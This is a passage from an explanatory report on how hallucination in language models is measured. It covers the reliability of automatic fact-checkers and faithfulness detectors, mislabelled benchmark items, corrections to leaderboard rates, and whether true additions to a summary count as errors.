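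In a study reported in The Brighter Side's *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, researchers gave ChatGPT a set of research hypotheses and asked ten times, in identical words, whether each was true or false. In 2025 its answers were consistent 86.8% of the time on average, but it got only 72.9% of the hypotheses right all ten times. For some hypotheses it answered "true" five times and "false" five times, so a single run could have recorded either answer.

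A better reference doesn't solve this. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested models on questions about British public services, which have official answers on the government's website, gov.uk. Every model's answers still varied very widely in quality, with a long tail of poor ones.

Repeating a test helps, especially when it has few questions. Over thousands of questions, differences between runs mostly cancel out in the average, as they did in PreciseWikiQA. Full Fact needs its daily repeats because it asks only 22 questions, so a single answer that flips from right to wrong moves a simple percentage score by 4.5 points. The repeats also show whether answers change from day to day, which a large one-off test can't.

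Fact checkers also change the web they test against. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims before and after it published articles about them. Multiple models gave misinformation at both stages. Nobody can rerun the first half, because the articles are now on the web. Niwa and colleagues excluded two fact-checking sites from their evidence because a checker could otherwise copy a published verdict instead of weighing the evidence.

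### How well automatic checkers agree with people

Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 to have one claim checked by hand. Their answers contained 11.3 claims on average, so checking a whole answer cost about $85. HalluHard examines up to 11,250 claims per model on its three subjects with citations. Checking that many by hand at the same price would cost roughly $84,000 for each model. Evaluators therefore use programs to check claims, so it matters how often the programs are right.

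In an early test published by its developers in 2024, the program SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The developers then checked 100 randomly chosen disagreements, with full access to the web, and sided with SAFE in 76. If every label on which SAFE and the raters agreed was correct, SAFE was right about 93% of the time (72% plus 76% of the remaining 28%). That estimate is generous, because SAFE and a rater can make the same mistake and because the people who settled the disagreements had built SAFE.

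More recent studies give figures from under 70% to nearly 100%, and much of the spread comes from differences in the human annotators' tasks. In the pilot on scientific claims, VeriScore agreed with human judgements of factuality 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27. The annotators agreed with one another only slightly more often, 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. The 69% may still overstate VeriScore's accuracy, since the annotators relied mainly on the search results it had retrieved.

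Agreement was higher in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026). Several LLM judges agreed with one annotator on between 80.4% and 90.2% of 102 claims, and two annotators who labelled 49 claims agreed on 87.8%. The best judges agreed with the annotator about as often as the two annotators agreed with each other. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the annotator accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter standard to overstatement, and more evidence wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

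The highest figures come from easier tasks. For *CAAFC* (2026), three postgraduate volunteers saw a claim with two pieces of evidence, chose the stronger piece and used it to label the claim true or false. When the language models were unanimous, their labels agreed almost perfectly with the volunteers' majority (kappa 0.946). But neither the volunteers nor the models had to find the evidence in this comparison, and leaving out claims on which the models disagreed probably removed the hard cases.

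In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), three annotators saw the judge's verdicts on 100 responses and marked whether they agreed. They agreed with 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of the verdicts, but people who see a verdict first may simply accept it. The third annotator's objections matched the others' hardly better than chance, and the researchers warn against reading the result as proof that the judge is reliable.

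A single agreement figure also hides which way a checker errs. Suppose that people audit an invented checker and confirm 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones, as might happen if it often fails to find evidence that exists. Such a checker would overstate error rates, and an evaluator could estimate by how much. If *f* is the share of claims that it labels unsupported, then

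```
estimated true share unsupported = 0.65 × f + 0.03 × (1 − f)
```

The corrected estimate is 21.6% for a model with 30% of its claims labelled unsupported, and 15.4% for a model with 20%. The models stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from ten percentage points to about six. The correction assumes that VeriScore makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models. It would probably raise more false alarms on a model that writes about obscure subjects, so evaluators would need to repeat the human audit on a sample from each new model. Auditing a few hundred claims would cost a few thousand dollars, which most organisations that publish rankings can afford.

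### Is checking as hard as knowing?

Vectara argued that a program that could spot hallucinations without a reference source would already be a solution to the hallucination problem. This is true of a perfect judge, since a developer could run it on every reply and withhold the false ones. A benchmark needs much less, because its judge can search the web, take minutes to check a claim that a chatbot produces in a second, and make some mistakes, as long as the evaluator knows roughly how many.

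Checking a claim with a search engine can also be much easier than recalling the fact. To answer from memory that Matija Radović played 25 games for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season, a model must have retained that number from its training. A judge only has to find a page with his statistics and compare. Haas and colleagues found that models that struggle with such questions from memory get nearly all of them right with search. This directly shows only that search makes answers easy to find, but a judge that can find the answer can also tell whether a model's answer matches it. The judge therefore doesn't need to be larger than the models it grades, as Vectara presumed it would.

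SimpleQA is a favourable case, however, because every question had to have supporting web pages. Niwa and colleagues tested six language models as checkers and found that accuracy fell when the models had to locate the relevant passage in longer or multiple sources. The spread between the models tripled when they had to select the source themselves. All six were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, so a good average can hide poor accuracy on the claims where errors matter most. Finding and choosing evidence seems to be harder for models than reading it, which would also explain the near-perfect agreement in *CAAFC*.

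Vectara's objection still holds for claims that a judge cannot check by searching. Kalai could see at once that DeepSeek-V3 had his birthday wrong, but a judge could do so only if the date were on a page it could open. This morning's news may not be on any reliable page yet, or may appear only on pages that repeat the rumour being tested. Outside evaluators cannot check a company's internal figures, though the company could check them against its own records.

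It doesn't hold for the many facts that are public, settled and well documented. The obstacles for those are the cost of human labels, the upkeep of answer keys and the mistakes of automatic checkers, all of which an evaluator can measure and reduce. But an evaluator can't assume that models make errors at the same rate on the remaining claims. Fan and colleagues found that models often guess about obscure subjects, where evidence is also hardest to find. An error rate measured only on claims that someone could settle is therefore probably too low for everything else a model writes.

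## Can automatic checkers tell a faithful summary from an unfaithful one?

Automatic fact checkers lose much of their accuracy when they have to find the evidence themselves. A summary test removes that step because the checker already has the source document. Vectara's case for its detector depends on the detector agreeing closely with human raters. Several groups, including Vectara's researchers, have since tested that agreement on modern language models' output.

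The earliest automatic scores, such as ROUGE, counted the words a summary shares with one written by a person. They are poor at finding errors, because "the clinic has 60 beds" shares four of its five words with "the clinic has 40 beds". QAGS, from 2020, turned a summary into questions, answered each one from the summary and again from the source, and compared the answers. SummaC and TRUE, both from 2022, moved the field towards checking whether the source entails the summary, and TRUE put many human-labelled datasets into one format so researchers could compare methods on the same examples. Trained detectors such as AlignScore, HHEM and MiniCheck followed, and since 2023 evaluators have also used LLM judges. Google's FACTS Grounding leaderboard combines the verdicts of three such judges to limit the effect of any one favouring its own output.

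### FaithBench

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had people label summaries from Vectara's own leaderboard and compared twelve detectors with the labels. More than half of the team worked at Vectara, so they had no obvious motive to make detectors look bad. They built the test as follows:

1. They took summaries by ten models from eight families, mostly small and cheap ones because more people use those.
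2. They ran five detectors on the summaries and looked for disagreement. The five were HHEM-2.1-Open, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, and two Google models, True-NLI and TrueTeacher.
3. They kept the 115 articles with the most disagreement, where detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries.
4. They removed articles with garbled text, and some about sports that the annotators did not know well enough.
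5. Eleven annotators, about half of whom had published research on hallucination, labelled the summaries. At least two people read each one, and they then discussed their differences.

The finished collection has 75 articles with ten summaries each, but the scores below come from the first version, which had 66. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unfaithful summaries that a detector flags and the share of faithful ones that it passes. A detector that flags everything, or flags at random, scores 50%.

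| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Used to pick the articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 57.7% | No |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | Yes |
| HHEM-2.1 | 55.7% | No |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 55.0% | No |
| MiniCheck (DeBERTa) | 55.0% | No |
| TrueTeacher | 54.2% | Yes |
| GPT-4 | 53.5% | No |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 51.4% | Yes |
| True-NLI | 50.6% | Yes |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 50.5% | No |
| HHEM-1 | 49.0% | No |
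| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.9% | Yes |

The choice of summaries partly explains these very low scores. When five detectors split three to two on a summary, at most three of them can be right, so their average accuracy on such summaries can't exceed 60%, however good they are on everything else. As Bao and colleagues warn, the scores therefore don't show how well detectors do on ordinary summaries.

The selection doesn't fully explain the low scores, though. The seven detectors that played no part in it averaged 53.7%, hardly better than the 51.5% of the five that did, so these summaries seem to be hard for detectors in general. They were hard for people too, and in the first round agreement between annotators was sometimes no better than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 0.75 out of a possible 1 for summaries labelled either consistent or clearly hallucinated, but it was lower when borderline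 labels were included.

FaithBench also can't show how often detectors fail together, because it picks articles by detector disagreement. If all five detectors miss the same hallucination, they agree, so the summary doesn't count as a hard case, and FaithBench probably contains few like it.

Tamber and colleagues ran a larger group of detectors on FaithBench, leaving out the borderline summaries, and on three collections not selected for disagreement: AggreFact, RAGTruth and TofuEval. The part of AggreFact they used contains summaries by systems that predate ChatGPT, while the summaries in the other two come from language models of about 2023. The table gives balanced accuracy for detectors that read the whole summary at once.

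| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0-Open | 78.9% | 53.4% | 56.5% | 50.5% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| AlignScore-large | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini as judge | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

HHEM-1.0, in the first row, produced the leaderboard's 2023 ranking. It did well on summaries by older systems but was barely better than chance on RAGTruth. The summaries in RAGTruth come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, much the same models as in Vectara's first table. The later version did better on RAGTruth, but its developers had trained it on part of that collection. The large LLM judges were correct about 80% of the time on ordinary summaries, which is useful but not nearly accurate enough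 to rank models by tenths of a percentage point.

### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues proposed a remedy called FaithJudge, which gives an LLM judge examples of the errors other models made when summarizing the same article. Along with the new summary, the judge receives those models' summaries, with annotations marking the unsupported words, the related passage in the source and the type of error.

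Tamber and colleagues tested FaithJudge on FaithBench by giving the judge nine labelled summaries of an article and asking about the tenth. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort, reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. Without the examples, the same model reached 68.8% with its best prompt. FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 unfaithful summaries (81%) and 27 of 203 faithful ones (13%). These figures exclude borderline summaries. Counting those as errors too lowered balanced accuracy to 77.6%.

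FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models was also closer to the human ranking. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge put six in the opposite order to the human labels, while the existing leaderboard reversed 16. The comparison is a little unfair to the leaderboard because it covers many easier articles, and a model that does badly on hard articles may do well on easier ones.

FaithJudge's main limitation is that it needs human-labelled summaries of every article. Once an article has them, the judge can assess any number of new models on it without further human work. But labelling nine summaries for each of the 7,731 articles in Vectara's current test would mean labelling almost 70,000, more than ninety times as many as FaithBench has. FaithJudge's own leaderboard uses only 72 articles from FaithBench and 439 sources from RAGTruth. The labelled examples also come from models from 2023 and 2024,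 so they may be less helpful for detecting new kinds of error.

The measured hallucination rate still depends heavily on the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 responses by o3-mini, which included answers and business descriptions as well as summaries. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 of them, o3-mini flagged 64 and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94, so a leaderboard could have reported a hallucination rate of 6%, 13% or 18%. The order of the models was more stable, since all three judges ranked Llama 4 Maverick below Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini.

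### Long documents and separate claims

Most of FaithBench's articles are under 400 words. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a test with longer sources that average 9,300 characters and run to 94,000. Detectors check 3,224 answers to questions about these sources, rather than summaries, but they still have to decide whether the source supports the text.

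The best detector was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a plain judging prompt. It flagged 82% of the unfaithful answers, and 60% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 0.694. About 35% of the answers were unfaithful, so it must have wrongly flagged roughly 29% of the faithful ones. Its F1 was about 0.72 on documents of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 0.62 on longer ones. A detector that Chen and colleagues trained on labelled answers dropped further, from 0.70 to 0.50. Some of the drop could reflect a different share of unfaithful answers among the longer documents, because F1 depends on that share, but every detector tested did worse on those documents. Vectara's current articles are up to 32,000 tokens long, longer than anything in TRIVIA+.

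TRIVIA+ also shows that an easy test can be misleading. The same training method produced an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, whose wrong answers a model wrote on request, but less than 0.7 on errors that models made without being asked to. *MiniCheck* (2024) excludes HaluEval from its test collection because errors written on request are unnatural.

Splitting a text into atomic claims might seem an obvious improvement, since one wrong detail can get lost in a long summary. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, tested a system that works this way. A small language model extracts the claims. The program cuts the source into chunks of five different sizes, at most 31 chunks in all, and an entailment model compares each claim with each chunk. It then computes:

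```
score of a claim s  = strongest support − strongest contradiction

hallucination score = 1 − (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

                      or 1 if any claim scores 0 or less
```

The program flags a text if its hallucination score is above 0.5. One clearly contradicted claim is enough, regardless of the other claims. If the source says 40 beds and the summary says 60, contradiction outweighs support and the claim's score is negative. An unsupported addition scores near zero, because the source neither supports nor contradicts it, and the program can miss it in a long summary. For example, if the addition scores 0.01 and every other claim scores 0.95, the program would flag a summary with three claims in total (hallucination score 0.79) but pass one with eight (0.46).

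On news summaries from the QAGS collection, the system caught 96% to 100% of the unfaithful ones, depending on which model extracted the claims, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were correct. When the entailment model alone compared the whole summary with the whole article, 83% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 52% of the unfaithful summaries. On summaries of dialogue, the best version of the system had an F1 of only 0.36, and fewer than a quarter of its flags were correct. Oukelmoun and colleagues deliberately used models small enough to run on a home computer, so larger ones may do better.

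Tamber and colleagues' results for checking claims separately are no more encouraging. With this method, HHEM-2.1-Open's score rose from 52.6% to 66.7% on FaithBench but fell from 69.4% to 60.9% on TofuEval. Checking each claim gives a detector more chances to find an error, but also more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Mislabelled test items

All of these comparisons assume that the human labels are right. Audits have repeatedly found that some aren't:

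- *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) reports that at least 6% of the items in AggreFact have the wrong label.
- *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes experts relabelling items from TRUE where language models disagreed with the label. They found errors in every collection they examined, including an estimated 8.1% of items in VitaminC, one of the collections used to train the first HHEM.
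- In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), auditors examined cases where a fact-checking model seemed to be wrong. They found 117 wrong labels and only 68 real mistakes by the model.
- *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) presents revised labels for RAGTruth that differ from the originals in 1,546 cases. In 676 of those, the original annotators had marked no hallucination at all. The most common addition, at 39% of the newly marked passages, was a generalisation that went beyond the source. Another 25% were errors of number or logic.

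Long documents make this worse. Individual annotators for TRIVIA+ chose the correct label about 77% of the time after two rounds of training. When two of them agreed, their label was correct 89% of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels for each sentence.

Wrong labels usually make a good detector look worse than it is. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector scores about 94%, so this effect is too small to explain scores in the fifties. Most of the audits also examine only items where a model's output differs from the label, so they find wrong labels that lower the model's score but miss those that match the model's own errors.

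Labels from another language model can inflate scores instead. Chen and colleagues had a model label the TRIVIA+ answers, and its labels were right 74.9% of the time. One LLM judge had an F1 of 0.929 when measured against those labels, but only 0.692 against the human labels. Validating one model's verdicts with another's may therefore measure little more than how similar the two are.

### What these errors do to a leaderboard

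A detector's errors affect a published hallucination rate in a simple way. Let *t* be the true share of unfaithful summaries, *r* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of faithful summaries that it wrongly flags. Then

```
published rate = r × t + f × (1 − t)
```

Suppose a detector catches 80% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones. That would be better than FaithJudge managed on FaithBench. For 1,000 summaries, the results are:

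| True rate | Unfaithful, flagged | Faithful, flagged | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 6.5% |
| 4% | 32 | 48 | 8.0% |
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 20.0% |
| 40% | 320 | 30 | 35.0% |

One model has a true error rate of 4% and another 2%, but the leaderboard shows the first as less than a quarter worse. Three-quarters of the checker's flags against the better model are false alarms. False alarms and misses cancel out when a model's true error rate is 20%, so the published rate is too high for models below that and too low for models above it.

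HHEM seems to err in the other direction, rarely flagging faithful summaries but probably missing many unfaithful ones. Vectara's lowest published hallucination rate in August 2025 was 0.6%, so its detector must have wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of that model's faithful summaries. Tamber and colleagues give two accuracy figures on FaithBench for HHEM-2.1-Open, which they say was the version the leaderboard used at the time. Combined with the numbers of faithful and unfaithful summaries, these figures imply that it caught only about 8% of the unfaithful ones and wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of the faithful ones.

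The checker must catch more than 8% of ordinary hallucinations, since FaithBench leaves out the obvious ones and HHEM-2.1-Open helped to pick the articles. But if it caught 30% of them and wrongly flagged 0.3% of faithful summaries, a true hallucination rate of 2% would be measured as 0.9%, and a true rate of 4% as 1.5%. Most of the leading models had published rates in that range in 2025, so their true rates could be several times higher.

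### Recovering the true rate

If *r* and *f* are known, an evaluator can turn the formula round:

```
true rate = (published rate − f) / (r − f)
```

If a detector catches 80% of unfaithful summaries (*r*) and wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones (*f*), a published hallucination rate of 6.5% becomes (6.5 − 5) / 75, or 2%, after correction, and 8.0% becomes 4%. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges and adds a confidence interval, because evaluators have to estimate *r* and *f* from a limited number of human labels.

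That uncertainty is large compared with the low rates on a summary leaderboard. If people confirm that 200 summaries are faithful and the detector flags ten of them, the estimate of *f* is 5%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. Dividing by *r* − *f* turns that into about four points on the corrected rate, which is too wide to be useful for a model whose true rate is 2%. To reduce that margin to half a point, the evaluator would need more than 12,000 confirmed faithful summaries.

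Comparing two models is easier if the detector has the same error rates on both, because any mistake in *f* then shifts both corrected rates by nearly the same amount. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows that with equal error rates, the measured gap between two versions of a system is smaller than the true gap but never has the wrong sign. A leaderboard would then rank models correctly, apart from random variation, even if its percentages were wrong.

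Comparisons between models become unreliable when the detector's error rates differ between them. Suppose one model has a true rate of 2% and another has 4%, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the first model's faithful summaries but only 3% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes in shorter, plainer sentences. The published rates are 6.5% and 6.1%, so the worse model appears better. Correcting both with *f* = 5% gives 2.0% and 1.4%, which widens the false gap because the correction divides the difference by 0.75.

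Several studies suggest that checkers often judge some models' output less accurately than others'. FaithJudge flagged fewer summaries by Command-R, Mistral and Qwen than human annotators did, so it probably overstated those models' faithfulness. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) reports signs that superficial features of the wording influence automatic scores. Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge three models' answers to the same 300 questions, with a prompt that asked about factual correctness. It wrongly flagged 6% of Gemma-2-9B's good answers, 9% of Llama-3-8B's and 22% of Mistral-7B's. The test used short-reference questions rather than summaries, but the problem isn't specific to questions.

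A good overall score for a judge doesn't rule out error rates that differ between prompts. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested a scorer on replies to questions about invented cities, films and scientists, under six kinds of prompt. Its overall F1 was 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. Those rates come from a few dozen replies each, and the variation was not statistically significant. In a larger set of matched replies, however, one prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference labels. A language model produced the reference labels, so human labels might have given a different figure again.

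*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which two LLM judges ranked two models in the wrong order. On a set of biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges' uncorrected scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. A correction that assumed each judge had the same error rates on both models' answers widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. It made the estimates worse because both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

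Fiedler had better results with a method that makes an estimate from human labels on a sample of each model's output and uses the judge only to refine it. This method put Gemma ahead, though by about 14 points rather than five. However, the method needs new human labels for every model, which removes much of the advantage of an automatic leaderboard.

People could instead check only the summaries that the detector flags, which would take less work. With 7,731 articles and a published rate of 6.5%, that is about 500 summaries per model. Checking them would remove the false alarms, leaving only the unfaithful summaries that the detector caught, which are 1.6% of all summaries in the example above. The resulting rate would still omit the unfaithful summaries that the detector missed. If the true rate is 2% and the detector catches 80% of unfaithful summaries, only about one in 230 unflagged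 summaries is unfaithful, so an evaluator would have to read thousands of them to estimate how many the detector missed.

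## Is a claim missing from the source a hallucination?

A BBC article quoted a speech by "Mr Juncker". BART, a language model trained to summarise such articles, called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". This was correct, but the article gave neither his first name nor his title. Even a perfect detector would leave the evaluator to decide whether such additions are errors. Vectara's rule counts them as errors. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022) use the example to argue that some hallucinations improve a summary.

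### What the reader asked for

One argument for counting true additions as hallucinations is that someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the document says. If a summary of a witness statement adds that it rained that evening, the reader will think the witness mentioned the rain. It may well have rained, but whether the witness remembered it could matter a great deal. The reader also has no easy way to check the addition, because it came from the model's memory and looks just like the sentences that came from the document. In tests like Vectara's, such an addition also breaks an instruction in the prompt.

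Bao and colleagues illustrate the strict view with a passage that says water has a smell. They write that a summary calling water odourless is a hallucination, even though the claim is true. This case is easier to judge than Juncker's first name, because the summary contradicts the passage and would mislead readers about what it says.

On the other hand, a hallucination in the ordinary sense is something made up, and Juncker's first name was not made up. Maynez and colleagues point out that people naturally use background knowledge when they summarise. A good sports report draws on an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience explains what that audience may not know. If an evaluator counts such explanations as hallucinations, the hallucination rate measures how closely a model keeps to its source. That is useful, but anyone who treats it as a measure of truthfulness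 will rate a model lower for being informative.

The dispute would hardly matter in practice if almost all additions were false, because counting every addition would give nearly the same result as counting only the false ones. Whether almost all additions are false has changed over time.

### How many additions are true

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 2,000 one-sentence summaries, which four systems had written for 500 BBC articles. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three annotators marked at least one word in common. Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of summaries were hallucinated, 63% to 72% added information missing from the article, and 17% to 20% distorted the article. The annotators then checked the hallucinated summaries against sources such as Wikipedia and Google. They found more than 90% of the additions false, so treating every addition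 as an error was a reasonable shortcut for those systems.

Counting every claim missing from the source as a hallucination was unfair to the journalists who wrote the articles. By that rule, 76.9% of their summaries contained hallucinations, compared with 73.1% of those by the best system, BertS2S. The collection uses each article's introductory sentence as the summary and the rest as the source, and journalists often put facts in the introduction that they don't repeat. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' summaries were factual and didn't check them. If they were factual, the rule ranked BertS2S above people who had made no errors, although only 35% of its summaries were either faithful to the article or judged true by all three annotators.

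Two years later, Cao and colleagues examined 800 summaries that BART had written of articles from the same BBC collection. They extracted 2,838 names, places, dates and other such details and sorted them:

| Type of detail | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| True addition | 441 | 15.5% |
| False addition | 421 | 14.8% |
| Distortion of the article | 55 | 1.9% |

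Slightly more than half of the additions were true. One summary said that the actress Keira Knightley had married in France, where the article only named Mazan, in Provence. BART wrongly placed the 2014 Sydney siege, which took place at the Lindt Cafe, at "the Waverley cafe". Cao and colleagues classed an addition as false if they could find nothing online to prove or disprove it, so the share of true additions may be a little higher.

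The gap between less than 10% true and 51% true is partly due to different counting methods. Maynez and colleagues judged each summary as a whole, so one false detail made the whole summary count as false. If a summary contains two additions and each has an even chance of being true, both will be true only a quarter of the time. Cao and colleagues judged each detail separately, but only names, numbers and similar details, which leaves out other kinds of invention. They also tested a newer model, BART. Neither figure is a reliable guide to current models, but Cao and colleagues' result is enough to show that an added detail is not necessarily false.

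They also showed that a program can tell true additions from false ones fairly well. Their method compares two probabilities for each detail, one from a model given only the rest of the summary and one from a model also given the article. False additions tended to get low probabilities from both. A simple classifier that used these probabilities and whether the detail appears in the article correctly labelled 91% of details as true or false. A rule that treats every detail absent from the article as false labelled 81% correctly.

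When Cao and colleagues trained a summariser with a penalty only for details that the classifier called false, the share of details classed as true rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, and true additions became slightly more common. These percentages probably overstate the improvement, because the classifier that guided the training also produced them. Still, a developer evidently doesn't have to remove true additions to reduce false ones.

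### Benign, questionable and in between

FaithBench, the collection of hard summaries that Bao and colleagues labelled, has separate labels for disputed cases. An "unwanted" hallucination contradicts the passage or adds something false. A "benign" one is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would accept or even welcome it. A case is "questionable" if people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination. A summary with several labels is classified by the worst one.

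Averaged over the ten models, 57% of the summaries were unwanted, 10% questionable, 10% benign and 23% free of any hallucination. FaithBench contains only hard cases, so these shares don't apply to ordinary summaries, but they do show how much a ranking can depend on the rule:

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
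| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% | 53.3% | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% | 64.0% | 69.3% |

GPT-4o ranks first of the ten models when only unwanted hallucinations count, but GPT-3.5 Turbo ranks first when all hallucinations count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from joint third to seventh because 21% of its summaries contained benign hallucinations but nothing worse, the highest share of any model. A company choosing between Claude and Gemini would pick a different model depending on whether it used the first or last column.

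The labels are hard to apply consistently. Agreement between annotators was 0.75 on summaries labelled either consistent or unwanted, but fell to 0.68 with benign as a third category. It was 0.58 when benign was grouped with consistent and questionable was the third category. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) blame the definitions, because readers differ in what they would welcome. They found a summary that dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, although the passage said only that it was the prize's 46th year. All the FaithBench annotators had labelled it consistent. Another passage reported an explosion at a factory in July 2013, and two of three annotators chose "questionable" for a summary that called it the last one.

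Ding and colleagues replace these labels with two that have stricter definitions. "Ambiguous" covers sentences whose label depends on how a reader interprets the wording of the summary or the document. "Out-Dependent" covers sentences that follow from the document only when it is combined with outside knowledge, and annotators had to cite a reliable web page for that knowledge. In one example, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A reader who knows that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket would call this a paraphrase, but other readers would need to look that up.

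They applied this scheme to 2,044 sentences from FaithBench's summaries and from new ones by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. The document supported 76% of them. About 14% were unfaithful, meaning they contradicted the document or added something that outside knowledge didn't support either, and 8% depended on outside knowledge. Fewer than 1% were ambiguous. All these models had received Vectara's earlier prompt, which included an instruction to stick to the passage.

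GPT-5's hallucination rate depends heavily on which sentences count. About 6% of its sentences were unfaithful, less than half the average. Another 15% depended on outside knowledge or were ambiguous, tied with DeepSeek-V3 for the highest share. If those count as hallucinations too, GPT-5's rate is about 21%, close to the average of 22% or 23%.

An automatic judge may not apply the strict rule even if the evaluator intends it to. When Ding and colleagues gave several language models the definitions and asked them to classify the sentences, the models mostly put those that depended on outside knowledge in the faithful categories. Like the golf fan, a judge with background knowledge of the green jacket may miss that the article never explains it. A published hallucination rate based on source-only checking may therefore include some true additions and omit others, depending on the judge's background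 knowledge.

### When the human summary scores worse

The journalists' problem has appeared again with current models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries from five collections with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Four programs, including SAFE, FActScore and VeriScore, split the summaries into claims and checked each one. In the main test, the programs could use both the source document and the web. The human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than the models' summaries, on a scale where 1 means the evidence supports every claim.

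The researchers then repeated the check with the web search switched off. The table gives the resulting scores, averaged over the four programs.

| What the summaries covered | Human | Average of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | 0.843 | 0.780 |
| Scientific papers, for general readers | 0.689 | 0.741 |
| Sets of news articles | 0.816 | 0.751 |
| Recorded research talks | 0.798 | 0.734 |
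| EU legal texts in 24 languages | 0.850 | 0.787 |

The human writers fell behind only on the scientific papers, where all five models beat them. These summaries were for people with no scientific training, so the writers explained terms and gave background that the papers left out, such as what a protein is. The programs had only the paper as evidence, so they counted these explanations as unsupported. When the programs could search the web again, the human score recovered to about its level on the other collections.

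The instructions also differed, in that the prompts for the other four collections prohibited adding anything absent from the source, while the prompt for scientific papers called for plain-language definitions of technical terms. A model that followed the scientific-paper prompt well would also have lost points if its summary was checked only against the source.

This is good evidence that the strict rule can penalise a writer for doing the job, but it is limited, because the human summaries came out ahead under either rule on four of the five collections. The use of web searches also weakens the comparison. The human summaries were already public, so a search could have found the summary itself, or news coverage based on it, and counted that as support. The researchers commissioned 120 new human summaries, but had people rate them instead of running the fact-checking programs on them. All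 four programs also used GPT-5.4 to do the checking, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent checks would be.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues attribute the result to people more often adding context on purpose, while models more often invent it. The scores fit this explanation but don't establish it, because they combine additions with distortions of the source. Counting true and false additions separately, as Cao and colleagues did for BART, would test the explanation more directly.

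### The same rule applied to open questions

The strict rule causes many more errors when the reference is a short answer. Valjakka and colleagues asked three small models 300 questions each and collected 900 answers. A human annotator labelled the answers for factual correctness, so a true claim missing from the reference did not count as a hallucination. The annotator labelled 401 of the 900 as hallucinated. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90%.

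Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers with different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or does not support, and barred outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt explained that a detail missing from the reference is not necessarily wrong, and instructed the judge to flag contradictions and specific false details.

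The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the annotator by kappa, calculated as follows:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

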